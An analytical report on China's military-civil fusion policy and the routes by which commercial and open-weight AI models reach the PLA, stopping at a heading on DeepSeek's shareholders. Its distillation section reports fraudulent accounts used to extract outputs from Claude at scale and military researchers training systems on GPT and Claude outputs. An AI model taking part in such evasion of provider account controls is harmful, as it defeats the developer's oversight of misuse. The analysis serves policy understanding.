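# China's Military-Civil Fusion and the Credibility of Chinese Restraint on Frontier AI

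## What military-civil fusion is and who governs AI in China

Military-civil fusion (*junmin ronghe*) is China's policy of joining its defence and civilian economies so that each can use the other's technology, people and capital. The Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs, together called the party-state, run the policy. Its military side is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Party. *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania, 2023), testimony to a US congressional commission, identifies artificial intelligence as one of the fields where the policy may matter most.

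China's party-state writes the rules for AI companies, and since 2023 it has also been telling other governments how the world should govern AI. It also gains military power from AI, which raises the question of whether its promises to limit the technology are credible. China states the military aim openly. The defence publisher Janes reports that China's five-year plan for 2026–30 prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, the PLA's term for fighting that relies on AI and related technologies.

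### From Deng's factories to Xi's commission

Deng Xiaoping's version of the policy ran in the opposite direction from today's. In 1978 Deng introduced civil-military integration (*junmin jiehe*). *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes it as a push for state-owned defence firms to make civilian goods. The aim was to help the economy and make the firms less wasteful. A 1957 policy for the arms industry had already used the phrase, but Deng reversed the priorities. Deng judged that no large war was coming soon, so the military build-up had to come second to growth. Civilian products rose from 8.2% of the defence industry's output in 1979 to 70% in 1989, according to the *China Security Report 2021* (2020) from NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute. The PLA also went into business, including hotels, and corruption spread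 as it did.

The Gulf War of 1991 led Chinese planners under Jiang Zemin to seek civilian science for their weapons, reversing the earlier flow from military to civilian industry. By 2000 the Party was calling for a defence industry that could work with the market. In Chinese, *jun zhuan min* means conversion from military to civilian use, and *min can jun* means civilian firms taking part in defence work. A language model that a commercial lab trains and the army then adopts is an example of *min can jun*.

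Hu Jintao gave the policy its present name. McFaul and colleagues date its introduction to 2007, while NIDS reports that Hu's leadership advocated "military-civil fusion" in December 2005, at an enlarged meeting of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Both dates may be right, if the phrase circulated among officers before it reached the public. Hu's version was broader than the earlier slogans. It aimed to draw private capital into education and personnel as well as technology.

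Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in March 2015. On 22 January 2017 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, decided to set up a central commission for it, headed by Xi. Xinhua's *Xi to head central commission for integrated military, civilian development* (2017) announced the decision the same day. (Some online listings date the commission to February 2014, which is when a separate Party group on cybersecurity began work.) The commission reports to the Politburo and to its Standing Committee, the small group of leaders at the very top.

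China created the commission to put higher-ranking officials in charge of fusion. Under Hu, coordination had apparently fallen to one department of an industry ministry, which could not compel generals or provincial governments to act. NIDS explains that they carried out fusion measures piecemeal or ignored them. The new commission included the vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, the finance minister and the head of the state planning agency, who could release money and give orders. Reforms in 2015 and 2017 also simplified the four permits that a private company needed for weapons work. By March 2016, more than 1,000 private firms already held the certificate for weapons research and production, 127% more than about five years earlier. McFaul and colleagues found that close to three-quarters of the PLA's main AI suppliers in 2023 and 2024 were companies that reported no state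 ownership.

In official fusion statistics, "civil" means non-military and includes many organisations that are not private. A Party secretary at the Dalian shipyard, which built the aircraft carrier *Shandong*, put the project's fusion rate at 77% because 412 of the 532 participating organisations came from the civil sector. Those 412 included state-owned enterprises and research institutes, so the number of private firms that helped build the ship is unclear.

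### Why the phrase went quiet

Recent Chinese policy documents rarely use the phrase "military-civil fusion". *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in The Diplomat, traces the phrase through the documents that analysts treat as authoritative. It last appeared in the government's annual work report in 2019, which also seems to be the last year Xi used it in public. The five-year plans of 2021 and 2026 omit it. The phrase is even harder to find in English because the official English text of the 2019 defence white paper translates it as "aligning civil and military endeavors".

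The phrase "integrated national strategic system and capabilities" has replaced "military-civil fusion". Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, describes it as a drive to pool civil and military, central and provincial, and state and private resources for strategic goals. Xi first used the phrase in 2017, at a meeting of the fusion commission. Cheung counted fewer than 20 mentions a year on average in major Chinese media and defence outlets from 2017 to 2021, then 127 in the first nine months of 2023, after Xi had spoken about it to military delegates at the national legislature.

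Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Struggles to Keep Military Construction Reform on Course at Two Sessions* treats military-civil fusion and the newer programme as two names for one strategy. Cheung calls the newer programme a bigger and bolder successor, yet also lists fusion among its components and reports that the fusion commission has been in charge of it. The two accounts differ on scale, but neither claims that China has stopped trying to bring civilian technology into the PLA.

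The reasons the older term faded are less certain than some accounts suggest. McFaul and colleagues say only that they are unclear. Cheung says that the authorities censored the term in 2019 as foreign criticism mounted, and the Diplomat article gives a similar explanation, that they wanted to avoid the drawbacks of publicity. The timing fits this explanation only loosely, because Washington's visa restrictions and investment ban aimed at fusion came in 2020, after the term had begun to disappear. The explanation therefore has to rest on the criticism and tighter export controls of the two years before.

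The evidence that the policy outlived its name is firmer. The Party Charter still listed fusion among seven national strategies after its 2022 revision. Shandong province's fusion commission was still operating in 2025. Guangdong's 2021 plan barely mentions fusion, but an appendix promises a separate five-year plan for it, which has never been made public. A joint laboratory in Qingdao that works with the navy's submarine academy dropped the phrase from its name but continued its research. Listed companies had also started obscuring the name of a state investment fund for dual-use technology, according to The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024).

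The party-state responded to foreign objections by changing its wording while keeping its military-civil fusion programme. This is an uncomfortable precedent for judging Chinese promises about AI, because a change of wording alone would prove little. But the party-state hid the programme poorly, and outsiders found it on provincial websites and in the Party's own charter.

### Who has authority over AI

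China has no single AI regulator. The central Party leadership exercises authority through the military and the government, and several Party commissions span both.

| Body | Where it sits | Its part in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo and its Standing Committee | Party | Set the line for every body below |
| Fusion commission | Party | Coordinates fusion across ministries, provinces and the PLA |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Party, since March 2023 | Oversees science policy; Cheung expects it to help lead strategic integration |
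| Central Military Commission | Party in practice, state in name as well | Commands the PLA and, through its departments, buys and develops weapons |
| State Council | Government | China's cabinet, which directs the ministries |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Party office and government regulator in one | Leads on rules for public AI services |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Government | Plans the economy and weighs regulation against growth |
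| Ministry of Science and Technology | Government | Led work on the national AI plan of 2017 |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Government | Promotes and regulates the technology industry; supervises the defence industry |
| Ministry of State Security | Government | Runs civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence |

The leading civilian agency on AI has changed several times. According to the Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy, the science ministry led after 2017, when the aim was to build an industry quickly. The CAC took over from 2020, when leaders felt technologically strong and worried about what recommendation algorithms were showing people. Then ChatGPT exposed a gap with the United States, the economy weakened, and the planning commission gained influence. It signed the July 2023 generative AI rules second, behind the CAC and ahead of five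 other agencies, and the order of signatures reflects influence. Carnegie sees a cycle in which leaders tighten control when they feel confident and loosen the rules when they feel anxious.

None of these bodies is independent of the Party. A ministry can restrain a company, and the Politburo can restrain a ministry, but no body in the table could hold the Politburo to a limit it had set for itself. The military channel has also been unstable recently. SinoInsider reports that Xi's leadership purged Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, in January 2026.

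### One ministry, several jobs

A state has a dual role when it both regulates a technology and gains power or money from it. In China, the party-state as a whole has this dual role, and so does the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) on its own.

According to the US-China Business Council's organisation chart, *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT)* (2020), the ministry regulates telecommunications and software and oversees the defence industry. *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology 2022 Annual Budget* (2022), translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, has a longer list of responsibilities: internet regulation, cybersecurity, industrial policy, military-civil fusion and the "seven sons of national defence", a group of universities with close ties to the arms industry. The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry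 for National Defence is part of the ministry. NIDS believes this agency supervises the defence companies, and reports that it has published lists to match the military with civilian technologies worth adopting.

The ministry has been doing more to promote AI. A restructuring announced in 2023 gave it responsibilities from the science ministry, and its new High-Tech Department has divisions for critical technologies and "future industries", according to China Policy's *industry ministry sets up high-tech department for future industries*. In January 2026 it posted policy opinions on AI in manufacturing, which CSET (2026) translated. The CAC, the lead regulator of public AI services, was among the agencies that jointly issued this industrial policy.

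An MIIT official who tightens a rule on AI developers may therefore slow down a supplier to the arms makers that colleagues supervise. An organisation chart cannot show whether this has ever influenced a decision. The overlap could also help with enforcement, since a ministry that handles both industries is well placed to know which models go where.

### What a promise of restraint would cover

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the systems it covers change from year to year. China's leaders saw DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, as a sign that Chinese developers had largely closed the gap with American ones. The model is also open-weight, meaning that its developer published the numerical values it learned in training. Anyone can run or modify an open-weight model without the developer's help, so an army can use one without a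 contract or a fusion policy.

"Restraint" can mean three things, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. Restraint on firms limits what companies may offer or do, for instance by making them register a chatbot before the public can use it. The state gives up little by imposing such limits and may gain control. Restraint on development limits the training of more capable models, whoever builds them, and a state that agreed to it would give up both economic growth and military potential. Restraint on the state limits the party-state's own military and intelligence uses of AI, for instance through a pledge to keep AI away from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. A government can regulate its companies strictly without accepting any limits on its military.

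Military-civil fusion ties China's commercial AI labs to the PLA. Where the PLA draws on commercial models, a cap on what the labs may train also limits what the PLA can get from them. Such a cap is therefore more valuable to other countries, and Beijing gives up more by accepting it.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety (preventing accidents and harm) or security (protection against enemies and threats to the state), so translators have to choose. When the Party's leadership called in July 2024 for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, the Carnegie Endowment translated it as "AI safety". When the legal scholar Zhang Linghan argued that failing to develop is the greatest threat to *anquan*, Carnegie wrote "security". Both choices are reasonable, but an English reader would not know that the Chinese word was the same.

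The term is ambiguous in Chinese as well as in translation. Until late 2022, according to Carnegie, "AI safety" in China mostly meant content control. Since then, a growing number of senior Chinese experts have also used it to mean catastrophic risks, including the loss of human control over AI. A Chinese commitment to AI *anquan* might therefore concern loss of control over AI, foreign hackers or forbidden political opinions, and only the details would show which.

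### Command system or uneven ambition

Foreign observers disagree about how far fusion reaches. Officials in the first Trump administration described it as compulsory. Vice President Mike Pence said in October 2019 that every company in China, including foreign firms, had to share its technology with the military. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said three months later that Chinese companies and researchers had to do so "under penalty of law". *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, which quotes both speeches, also describes the policy as a requirement on companies, research bodies and individuals.

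Others see fusion as an ambition that officials carry out unevenly, and much of their evidence comes from inside the PLA. NIDS cites Jiang Luming, a professor at the PLA's National Defence University, who called the cooperation between the military and local governments fragmented, with each side acting on its own. The law guaranteed defence contractors profits in proportion to their costs, which gave them little reason to become efficient. The legislature put fusion on its programme in 2018, but China still had no binding national law on it in late 2020. NIDS passes on the view that vested interests in the ministries, the provinces and the military were to blame. The 2026 five-year plan repeats long-standing defence policies, which Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* takes as a sign that earlier reforms had limited effect. McFaul and colleagues also say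 it is unclear whether fusion is the reason so many private AI suppliers have arrived.

The second reading is better supported as a description of how fusion worked in the 2010s, but the evidence for it has limits. Jiang and the other Chinese critics want more fusion, so they have reason to emphasise its failures, and the most detailed accounts of those failures date from before public discussion of the policy faded. Pompeo's claim about the law also has some basis. No fusion statute compelled companies to hand over technology, but NIDS points to two other laws, on defence mobilisation and on intelligence work, that oblige organisations to assist the state. The state could have the power to compel firms but rarely use it, with the army getting most of what it wants through ordinary contracts.

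If the command reading is right, every Chinese lab is a potential arms supplier, but Beijing could also make every lab stop, as a limit on development would require. If fusion is patchy, fewer labs serve the PLA, but the leadership may find it harder to enforce a limit in provinces that compete to attract AI companies. If those who fear fusion most doubt a Chinese promise to limit AI, their doubt has to be about Beijing's willingness to keep it, because they are describing a state unusually able to do so.

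## How commercial AI reaches the Chinese military

Most of the commercial AI that outsiders can trace to the PLA arrived through ordinary purchasing, in which a unit publishes a request, companies and universities bid, and the PLA announces the winner. Other routes are harder to trace. A supplier that did one job well may be invited to do the next, and a university may share its research with an arms maker. A contractor may install another company's model on a military network, and a PLA laboratory may download a model without telling anyone. The company that built the model takes part in some of these routes but doesn't know about others, so its promise to keep the model from the PLA would block only some of them.

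### Open tenders

McFaul and colleagues at CSET built the fullest public record of open tenders. Their dataset contains 2,857 notices from January 2023 to December 2024 in which the PLA announced the winner of an AI-related contract. They picked these out of a much larger set of military procurement documents with keyword searches and a language model, then used language models to extract the bidders, winners and prices. They checked a sample by hand. In total, 3,789 organisations bid, and 1,560 won at least one contract.

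The ownership figures cover only the 338 organisations that won two or more contracts, with subsidiaries' wins credited to their parents. The study did not classify the much larger number that won only one. It uses the term "nontraditional vendors" for companies that report no state ownership. These made up 243 of the 338 organisations (72%) and won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions.

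Within the group of 338, private companies won the most contracts but only about a quarter of the money. State-owned companies received $242.9 million, nontraditional vendors $100.8 million and research institutions $43.4 million. State-owned winners averaged $747,340 per contract, over four times the average for nontraditional vendors. Across all the notices, the 2,090 that list prices total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract, while China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year.

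Few of these vendors resemble a frontier AI lab. Only iFlytek Digital, a speech-technology company, had as many as 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and one for decision support. PIESAT, a Shanghai-listed satellite-data company, won contracts worth $572,622 for a big-data and AI system and $222,111 for a drone training simulator. Chengdu JOUAV Automation won 12 contracts, mostly for drones. Sichuan Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, in one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system.

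Tengden also shows how an ownership label can obscure a company's ties. Its founder came from a senior post at a state aircraft design institute, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in the company. iFlytek, the former parent of iFlytek Digital, sold its shares in 2021, but iFlytek executives were the beneficiaries behind the new owners. McFaul and colleagues accept that many of the vendors they classify as nontraditional almost certainly have indirect or informal ties to the state.

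The study's definition of "AI-related" is also broad, covering virtual reality, logistics systems, smart manufacturing and drones as well as language models. The notices end in December 2024, weeks before DeepSeek released R1. The study is good evidence that a broad commercial technology sector sells to the PLA, but it offers little evidence about the few labs whose restraint other governments would most want.

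Purchasing was growing. Some records from early 2023 are missing, so the years can only be compared from May to December. Over those months, the number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of about 20%, although the study reports 16%. The recorded value rose 12.5%, to $183.2 million.

Seventy-three of the nontraditional vendors were founded between 2015 and 2017, but this may not be a result of fusion policy, since China's civilian technology sector was growing fast anyway. The data also exclude everything classified, so they undercount military purchases by an unknown amount and may misrepresent the mix of purchases.

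### What the PLA asks for

Award notices give a title, a winner and often a price, but the requests for proposals that precede them are more detailed. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published over the same two years. It concentrates on command, intelligence, surveillance, cyber and targeting, and sets aside most requests about robots, vehicles and chips.

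Like many armies, the PLA wants software that helps officers make decisions. It has an extra reason to want this, because it regards its own officer corps as weak and hopes software can compensate. One unit asked for a system to predict how certain kinds of world events would develop. Another wanted large general-purpose models to work together on video, speech, text and code from news and government sources. A third wanted a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Other requests covered finding American ships and submarines, recognising people by their gait, and both making and detecting deepfakes.

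Most of these projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think the short deadlines suggest experimentation and prototyping. They also think the PLA described such sensitive needs openly to reach commercial vendors that had never worked with it. China's defence conglomerates have struggled to build this kind of technology themselves.

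The PLA may not have received what it requested. A unit may also advertise a project and never publish the result, so the gap between 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards does not show how many requests failed. The quotations are hard to check because the requests are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual documents due to their sensitivity.

### After the first contract

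Winning a small open tender can be worth more to a company than the contract price. According to McFaul and colleagues, a supplier that performs well can gain access to contracts that the PLA never advertises, some awarded by invitation and some to a single chosen supplier. These can pay better than civilian work, where competition holds margins down. Registered military suppliers can also get subsidies and a better reputation. These benefits would explain why thousands of organisations bid for contracts that are mostly small.

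It also means that the public record becomes less complete as a company's relationship with the PLA deepens. A company's first sale may appear in an award notice while later sales do not. A lab that disappears from the notices may have left the military market or moved into the part of it that outsiders cannot see.

### Universities and joint research

Research institutions, whose work for the PLA is unsurprising, won 423 contracts in the CSET data. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92, worth $19.8 million, and the "seven sons of national defence" won 114.

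Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University seven. Both are civilian universities known internationally for AI research. Tsinghua's contracts included software that generates virtual targets for testing drones. Both universities have also signed cooperation agreements with state arms makers, Shanghai Jiao Tong with the main aircraft and shipbuilding groups and Tsinghua with two missile and space groups. Such agreements let methods and trained people move between civilian and military laboratories without anyone buying a product.

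Outsiders who judge universities by reputation would miss some of those doing military work. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute rates Chinese universities by how risky their defence ties make them as partners. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, it rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and had not rated the other eight. East China Normal University, which it rated low, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned platforms map their surroundings. The CSET researchers stress that contracts like this are for applied work with clear military uses.

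### What keeps private suppliers out

State groups still dominate. Eleven of the 15 organisations with the most AI-related awards were state-owned companies or defence-affiliated research institutions, and China Electronics Technology Group alone won 90 contracts. The PLA historically let only state defence groups compete for major weapons contracts, and usually dealt with a single chosen supplier. Those groups are still sheltered from competition there. The nontraditional vendors are also small. They made up 208 of the 214 firms with less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders have committed to a company.

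Nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts on which they appear as bidders, and state-owned companies won 63%. McFaul and colleagues read this as a challenge to the idea that state firms face little competition. But each notice names only the three most competitive bids, so the win rates exclude lower-ranked bids, which weakens the comparison.

Secrecy is another barrier. A company cannot take on classified weapons projects without a permit covering the protection of secrets. A young AI company that wants to publish research, hire freely and sell abroad has reasons not to apply for one. Simpler permitting since 2017 has lowered this barrier but not removed it.

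Fraud is another problem in military procurement. In July 2023 the PLA's Equipment Development Department publicly asked for reports of procurement wrongdoing dating back to October 2017. Li Shangfu, who had run the department for most of that time, lost his post as defence minister three months later, and the Party expelled him in 2024 for bribery. Corruption on this scale discourages honest bidders who lack connections. It also makes award notices less useful as evidence, because a contract won through connections may never have produced a working system.

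### Commercial models on military networks

The PLA can avoid most of these barriers by using a published model. If a unit can obtain the model without going through its developer, the developer needs no permit or clearance. A contractor that already has both can install the model. Such a contractor is an integrator, a company that assembles other firms' hardware and software into a working system.

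A November 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China provides most of the evidence that the PLA wants commercial AI. Most of the report concerns American businesses that use Chinese models, but the committees also examined Chinese military purchasing records. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five notices that name leading Chinese labs' models.

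| Date | Models | What the PLA wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A model on a military office network that the unit could adapt |
| January 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system, able to support development work with both |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax | Tools for writing software and building AI agents, on a network with no internet access |
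| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | Support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a cyber range |

The July request, the most plainly military item in the table, is for a cyber range, a closed set of computers on which people train in attack and defence. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The May document was only a request for comments, which is an earlier stage than a tender, and none of the five items proves that anyone delivered a working system.

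The wording of the notices suggests that buyers and developers did not work closely together. In January the PLA sought servers, which a hardware company could supply. In July a medical buyer would accept either DeepSeek or Qwen. A buyer with a close partnership with one lab would be unlikely to write a tender that way. The July notice reads more like a request for a computer system that can run either of two widely available programs.

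The available models have quickly become more capable, though. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American lab reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into an attack, without human help. The lab rated the model close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier because of its hacking ability. The US standards institute NIST judged Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. A PLA unit that downloads such a model today gets a far more capable system than the unit that asked for GLM in 2024.

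### The visits to Zhipu

Separately from the purchasing records, the committees found that people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They concluded with "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company.

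In American intelligence writing, that phrase usually marks a conclusion that is plausible and credibly sourced but not sufficiently corroborated. The public report does not describe what the visitors discussed. They might have come to buy something, ask for technical help, recruit staff or look at a security problem. The committees may know more, because the report has a classified annex, but outsiders cannot rely on evidence they have not seen.

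Even so, the visits are better evidence about a leading lab than anything in the table above. If the committees have identified the visitors correctly, members of a military cyber unit visited a frontier developer in person, while the notices show only that the PLA wanted to run certain models.

### Downloads and distillation

To use an open-weight model, a military unit copies the published file to a server on a closed network and runs it there. The unit can then train the model further on its own documents. No queries go back to the developer, so the developer cannot see the use, charge for it or switch it off. The developer's licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer has no means of knowing that someone has broken it.

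When a company keeps a model on its own servers, users send it questions over the internet and get back answers, so the company can watch for abuse and close accounts. A military has good reason to avoid sending secrets to those servers, but some PLA researchers have found a way to get part of the benefit anyway.

Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military-linked researchers widely use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a more powerful one, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified those and found about two dozen more cases.

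The clearest case is PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they trained a Chinese model and ran it entirely inside military networks. To produce the training data, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code. Reuters describes the code as sensitive, and it is unclear why the unit would send it to an American company. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media.

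The headline number needs some care, because distillation is an ordinary technique and much of it involves no American model. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology used it to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, where it could help with navigation and targeting if the drone lost its radio link. The Academy of Military Sciences used it similarly for target recognition in simulated naval operations. Nothing in the reported details of either project points to OpenAI or Anthropic. The two American models that the report names were small or old by 2026, and a published paper does not show that soldiers have the system.

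A distilled model also inherits only part of its teacher's ability. In *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, describes the method as a transfer of selected capabilities into a cheaper system under local control. That may be enough for many military jobs, such as recognising ships from a drone. Some PLA researchers have started to worry that others will use the same technique on Chinese models. In January 2026, a team at the Army Engineering University proposed defences against outsiders who might copy a Chinese model through its public answers.

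Capabilities distilled from American models could also reach the PLA through open-weight Chinese models. Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of running more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April and June 2026 to speed up Chinese AI development. China rejects such American accusations and says that US firms use similar practices. If Anthropic is right, and if the results went into published Qwen models, a PLA unit could acquire some of Claude's ability by downloading Qwen, without contacting either company. Civilian use of distillation is spreading. A wider Reuters review of more than 300 documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that Chinese organisations were using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways.

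### The Pentagon's list

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the robot maker Unitree to its list of "Chinese military companies". The list grew to 188 entities from roughly 130 a year before, according to ABC News' *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD to Chinese military* (2026).

The legal definition of a "Chinese military company" is much wider than the name suggests. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), it covers companies that certain Chinese military, security or government bodies own or control, companies merely affiliated with those bodies, and companies that contribute to the defence industry through military-civil fusion. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) notes that affiliation with the industry ministry, MIIT, can be enough for a company to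 count as a fusion contributor.

The Pentagon explains why it listed each company in a sentence or two in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). For Alibaba, Baidu and the AI company SenseTime, it cites an indirect affiliation with the regulator of state-owned assets and an affiliation with MIIT, but no contract, product or military customer. MIIT oversees so much of civilian industry that a link to it is weak evidence of military work. The notice also alleges that Tencent is indirectly affiliated with the PLA, but does not explain how.

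JOUAV's entry is stronger, since the Pentagon alleges a direct affiliation with the PLA and the CSET data independently show 12 contracts. Yet the list omits iFlytek Digital, which has 20 contracts, as well as DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. Absence from the list does not show that a company has no military ties, because the law covers only companies that operate in the United States. Using the list to identify who sells AI to the PLA would wrongly include some companies and miss others.

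Alibaba and Baidu both reject the Pentagon's label. Alibaba told the state-run Global Times that it is neither a military company nor part of any fusion strategy, and Baidu called the suggestion entirely baseless (*Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms*, 2026). Alibaba then sued, arguing that its business is commercial and has no connection to China's military (Dang, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist*, 2026). In October a federal judge ruled for Alibaba that the government may not refuse Pentagon contracts to companies just because their lobbyists also work for Alibaba (*China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban*, 2026). The ruling did not settle whether Alibaba belongs on the list.

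The companies making these denials have much to lose. The Pentagon can no longer sign contracts with listed companies, and from June 2027 it must also avoid many goods and services that contain their products. But the denials do not contradict the procurement records, because PLA units could run Qwen on servers bought from another supplier even if Alibaba had no military business.

### Does using a model make its developer a supplier?

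The PLA's use of a company's open-weight model does not show that the company works for the PLA, because anyone can obtain the model file and needs nothing else from the developer. People often make this inference in public arguments about Chinese AI. It is usually safe for a drone, because somebody had to build and sell the aircraft.

An organisation's use of a model does not show that the developer works with that organisation. If it did, OpenAI would be a supplier to Unit 96941, and Anthropic would be helping a university with ties to the arms industry to monitor social media, although Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The House committees' own investigation found that Airbnb runs a customised version of Qwen for customer support on servers in the United States. Airbnb told investigators that it had never paid a Chinese model developer or signed an agreement with one. The PLA could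 also use Qwen without dealing with Alibaba.

Public evidence shows that iFlytek Digital, JOUAV and Tengden have sold to the PLA. Zhipu has probably had contact with a PLA cyber unit, for unknown reasons. For DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, the procurement records show only that the PLA wanted their models.

These four could still have military business, since invitation-only contracts leave little public trace. A lab could also publish a model for everyone while quietly helping one military customer adapt it, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from the military adapting the open weights on its own. Even a contract would not prove that the state had forced a company to help, since the US military also buys from commercial AI labs.

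For a promise of restraint, the important point is who would have to keep it.

| Route | What the model's developer has to do | What could close the route |
|---|---|---|
| Open tender | Bid, or sell through a bidder | A ban on military sales, which award notices would help to check |
| Follow-on or invitation-only contract | Deliver in private | The same ban, with little for outsiders to check |
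| Joint research | Nothing, if a university does the work | Limits on what universities do with the PLA and arms makers |
| Integrator | Nothing, if the weights are public | Keeping new weights private, or a PLA rule against using them |
| Direct download | Nothing | Keeping new weights private, or a PLA rule against using them |
| Distillation of a foreign model | Nothing | Better account checks by the foreign developer |

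A Chinese lab that sincerely renounced military work would close only the routes to the PLA that need its cooperation. Beijing could go further by stopping labs from publishing their weights, but it would lose the foreign users whom open models attract, and the PLA could still ask the labs for their models directly. No developer can recall a model that a military unit has already copied. Limiting AI development would restrict the PLA more than either step, but the PLA would still have its existing models and whatever it could distil from foreign ones.

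## The party-state as investor, customer and legal superior of AI firms

A limit on AI development would deprive China's leaders of more than military capability, because AI companies also give the party-state policing tools, economic growth that local officials can take credit for, and influence over the foreigners who use Chinese models. The party-state in turn has leverage over these companies as a shareholder, as a customer and through the law. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) examine the state as an investor, a regulator and a buyer for public bodies. Using company filings, local policies and contracts, they argue that it commands private AI firms much less than most accounts assume.

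### Small stakes with seats attached

Much state money reaches young technology companies through government venture funds, often called guidance funds. A government commits part of the capital, outside investors add theirs, and the fund buys shares in companies in industries the government wants to grow. China had such funds from 2005, and governments set up an average of 238 new ones a year between 2013 and 2018, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The 2017 national AI plan directed this system towards AI. The funds also operated in inland provinces where private venture capital was scarce.

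The state's stakes in the best-known companies are mostly small or zero. Between 2017 and 2019 the science ministry named 15 "AI National Champions" and gave each a field to lead, such as self-driving vehicles for Baidu and medical imaging for Tencent. Cheng and Lim found that state shareholders owned an average of 6.17% of these companies and nothing at all in ten of them. The camera maker Hikvision, at 41.6%, accounts for much of the average, which drops to 3.6% without it. (Their text says that the state holds equity in only three of the 15, but their own table lists five.)

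These figures leave out stakes in subsidiaries, because Cheng and Lim recorded shareholdings only at the listed parent company, or at the main operating company if there was no listed parent. Special management shares, also called golden shares, are often held in subsidiaries. Such a stake is usually about 1% but carries special rights, such as a veto over senior appointments or the direction of investment. The Party first proposed these shares in 2013, for state media companies undergoing restructuring. A fund controlled by the internet regulator, the CAC, has since bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba, which gives the CAC a financial interest in companies it regulates. Tencent and Alibaba Cloud nevertheless both appear in the table at zero.

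An ordinary minority stake can also bring influence. When a subsidiary of the state-owned operator China Mobile bought into the speech-technology company iFlytek, it got a seat on the board and another on the supervisory board. iFlytek also created a strategy committee with at least one director chosen by China Mobile. In return, China Mobile agreed not to raise its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders. At the insurer Ping An, the Party secretary of a state investor with 5.29% of the shares sits on the committee that advises on strategy and large investments. Ping An reports that it adopted all of the committee members' suggestions, which may be because the committee is powerful or because it seldom suggests anything the company does not want to do.

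Cheng and Lim think Beijing keeps its stakes low because private managers move faster and because foreign regulators are less suspicious of companies with little state ownership. If they are right about the second motive, low state ownership is weak evidence of independence, since Beijing keeps its stakes low partly to make companies look independent.

Political appointments connect founders to the state without any shares changing hands. Cheng and Lim cite a study of China's 100 largest private companies that found only five founders or controllers with no formal ties to the party-state. Tencent's Pony Ma has sat in the national legislature and Baidu's Robin Li in the national advisory body. Founders also use these seats to advance their business interests, as Li did when he pressed for rules that would help self-driving cars, in which Baidu had invested heavily.

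### DeepSeek's state shareholders

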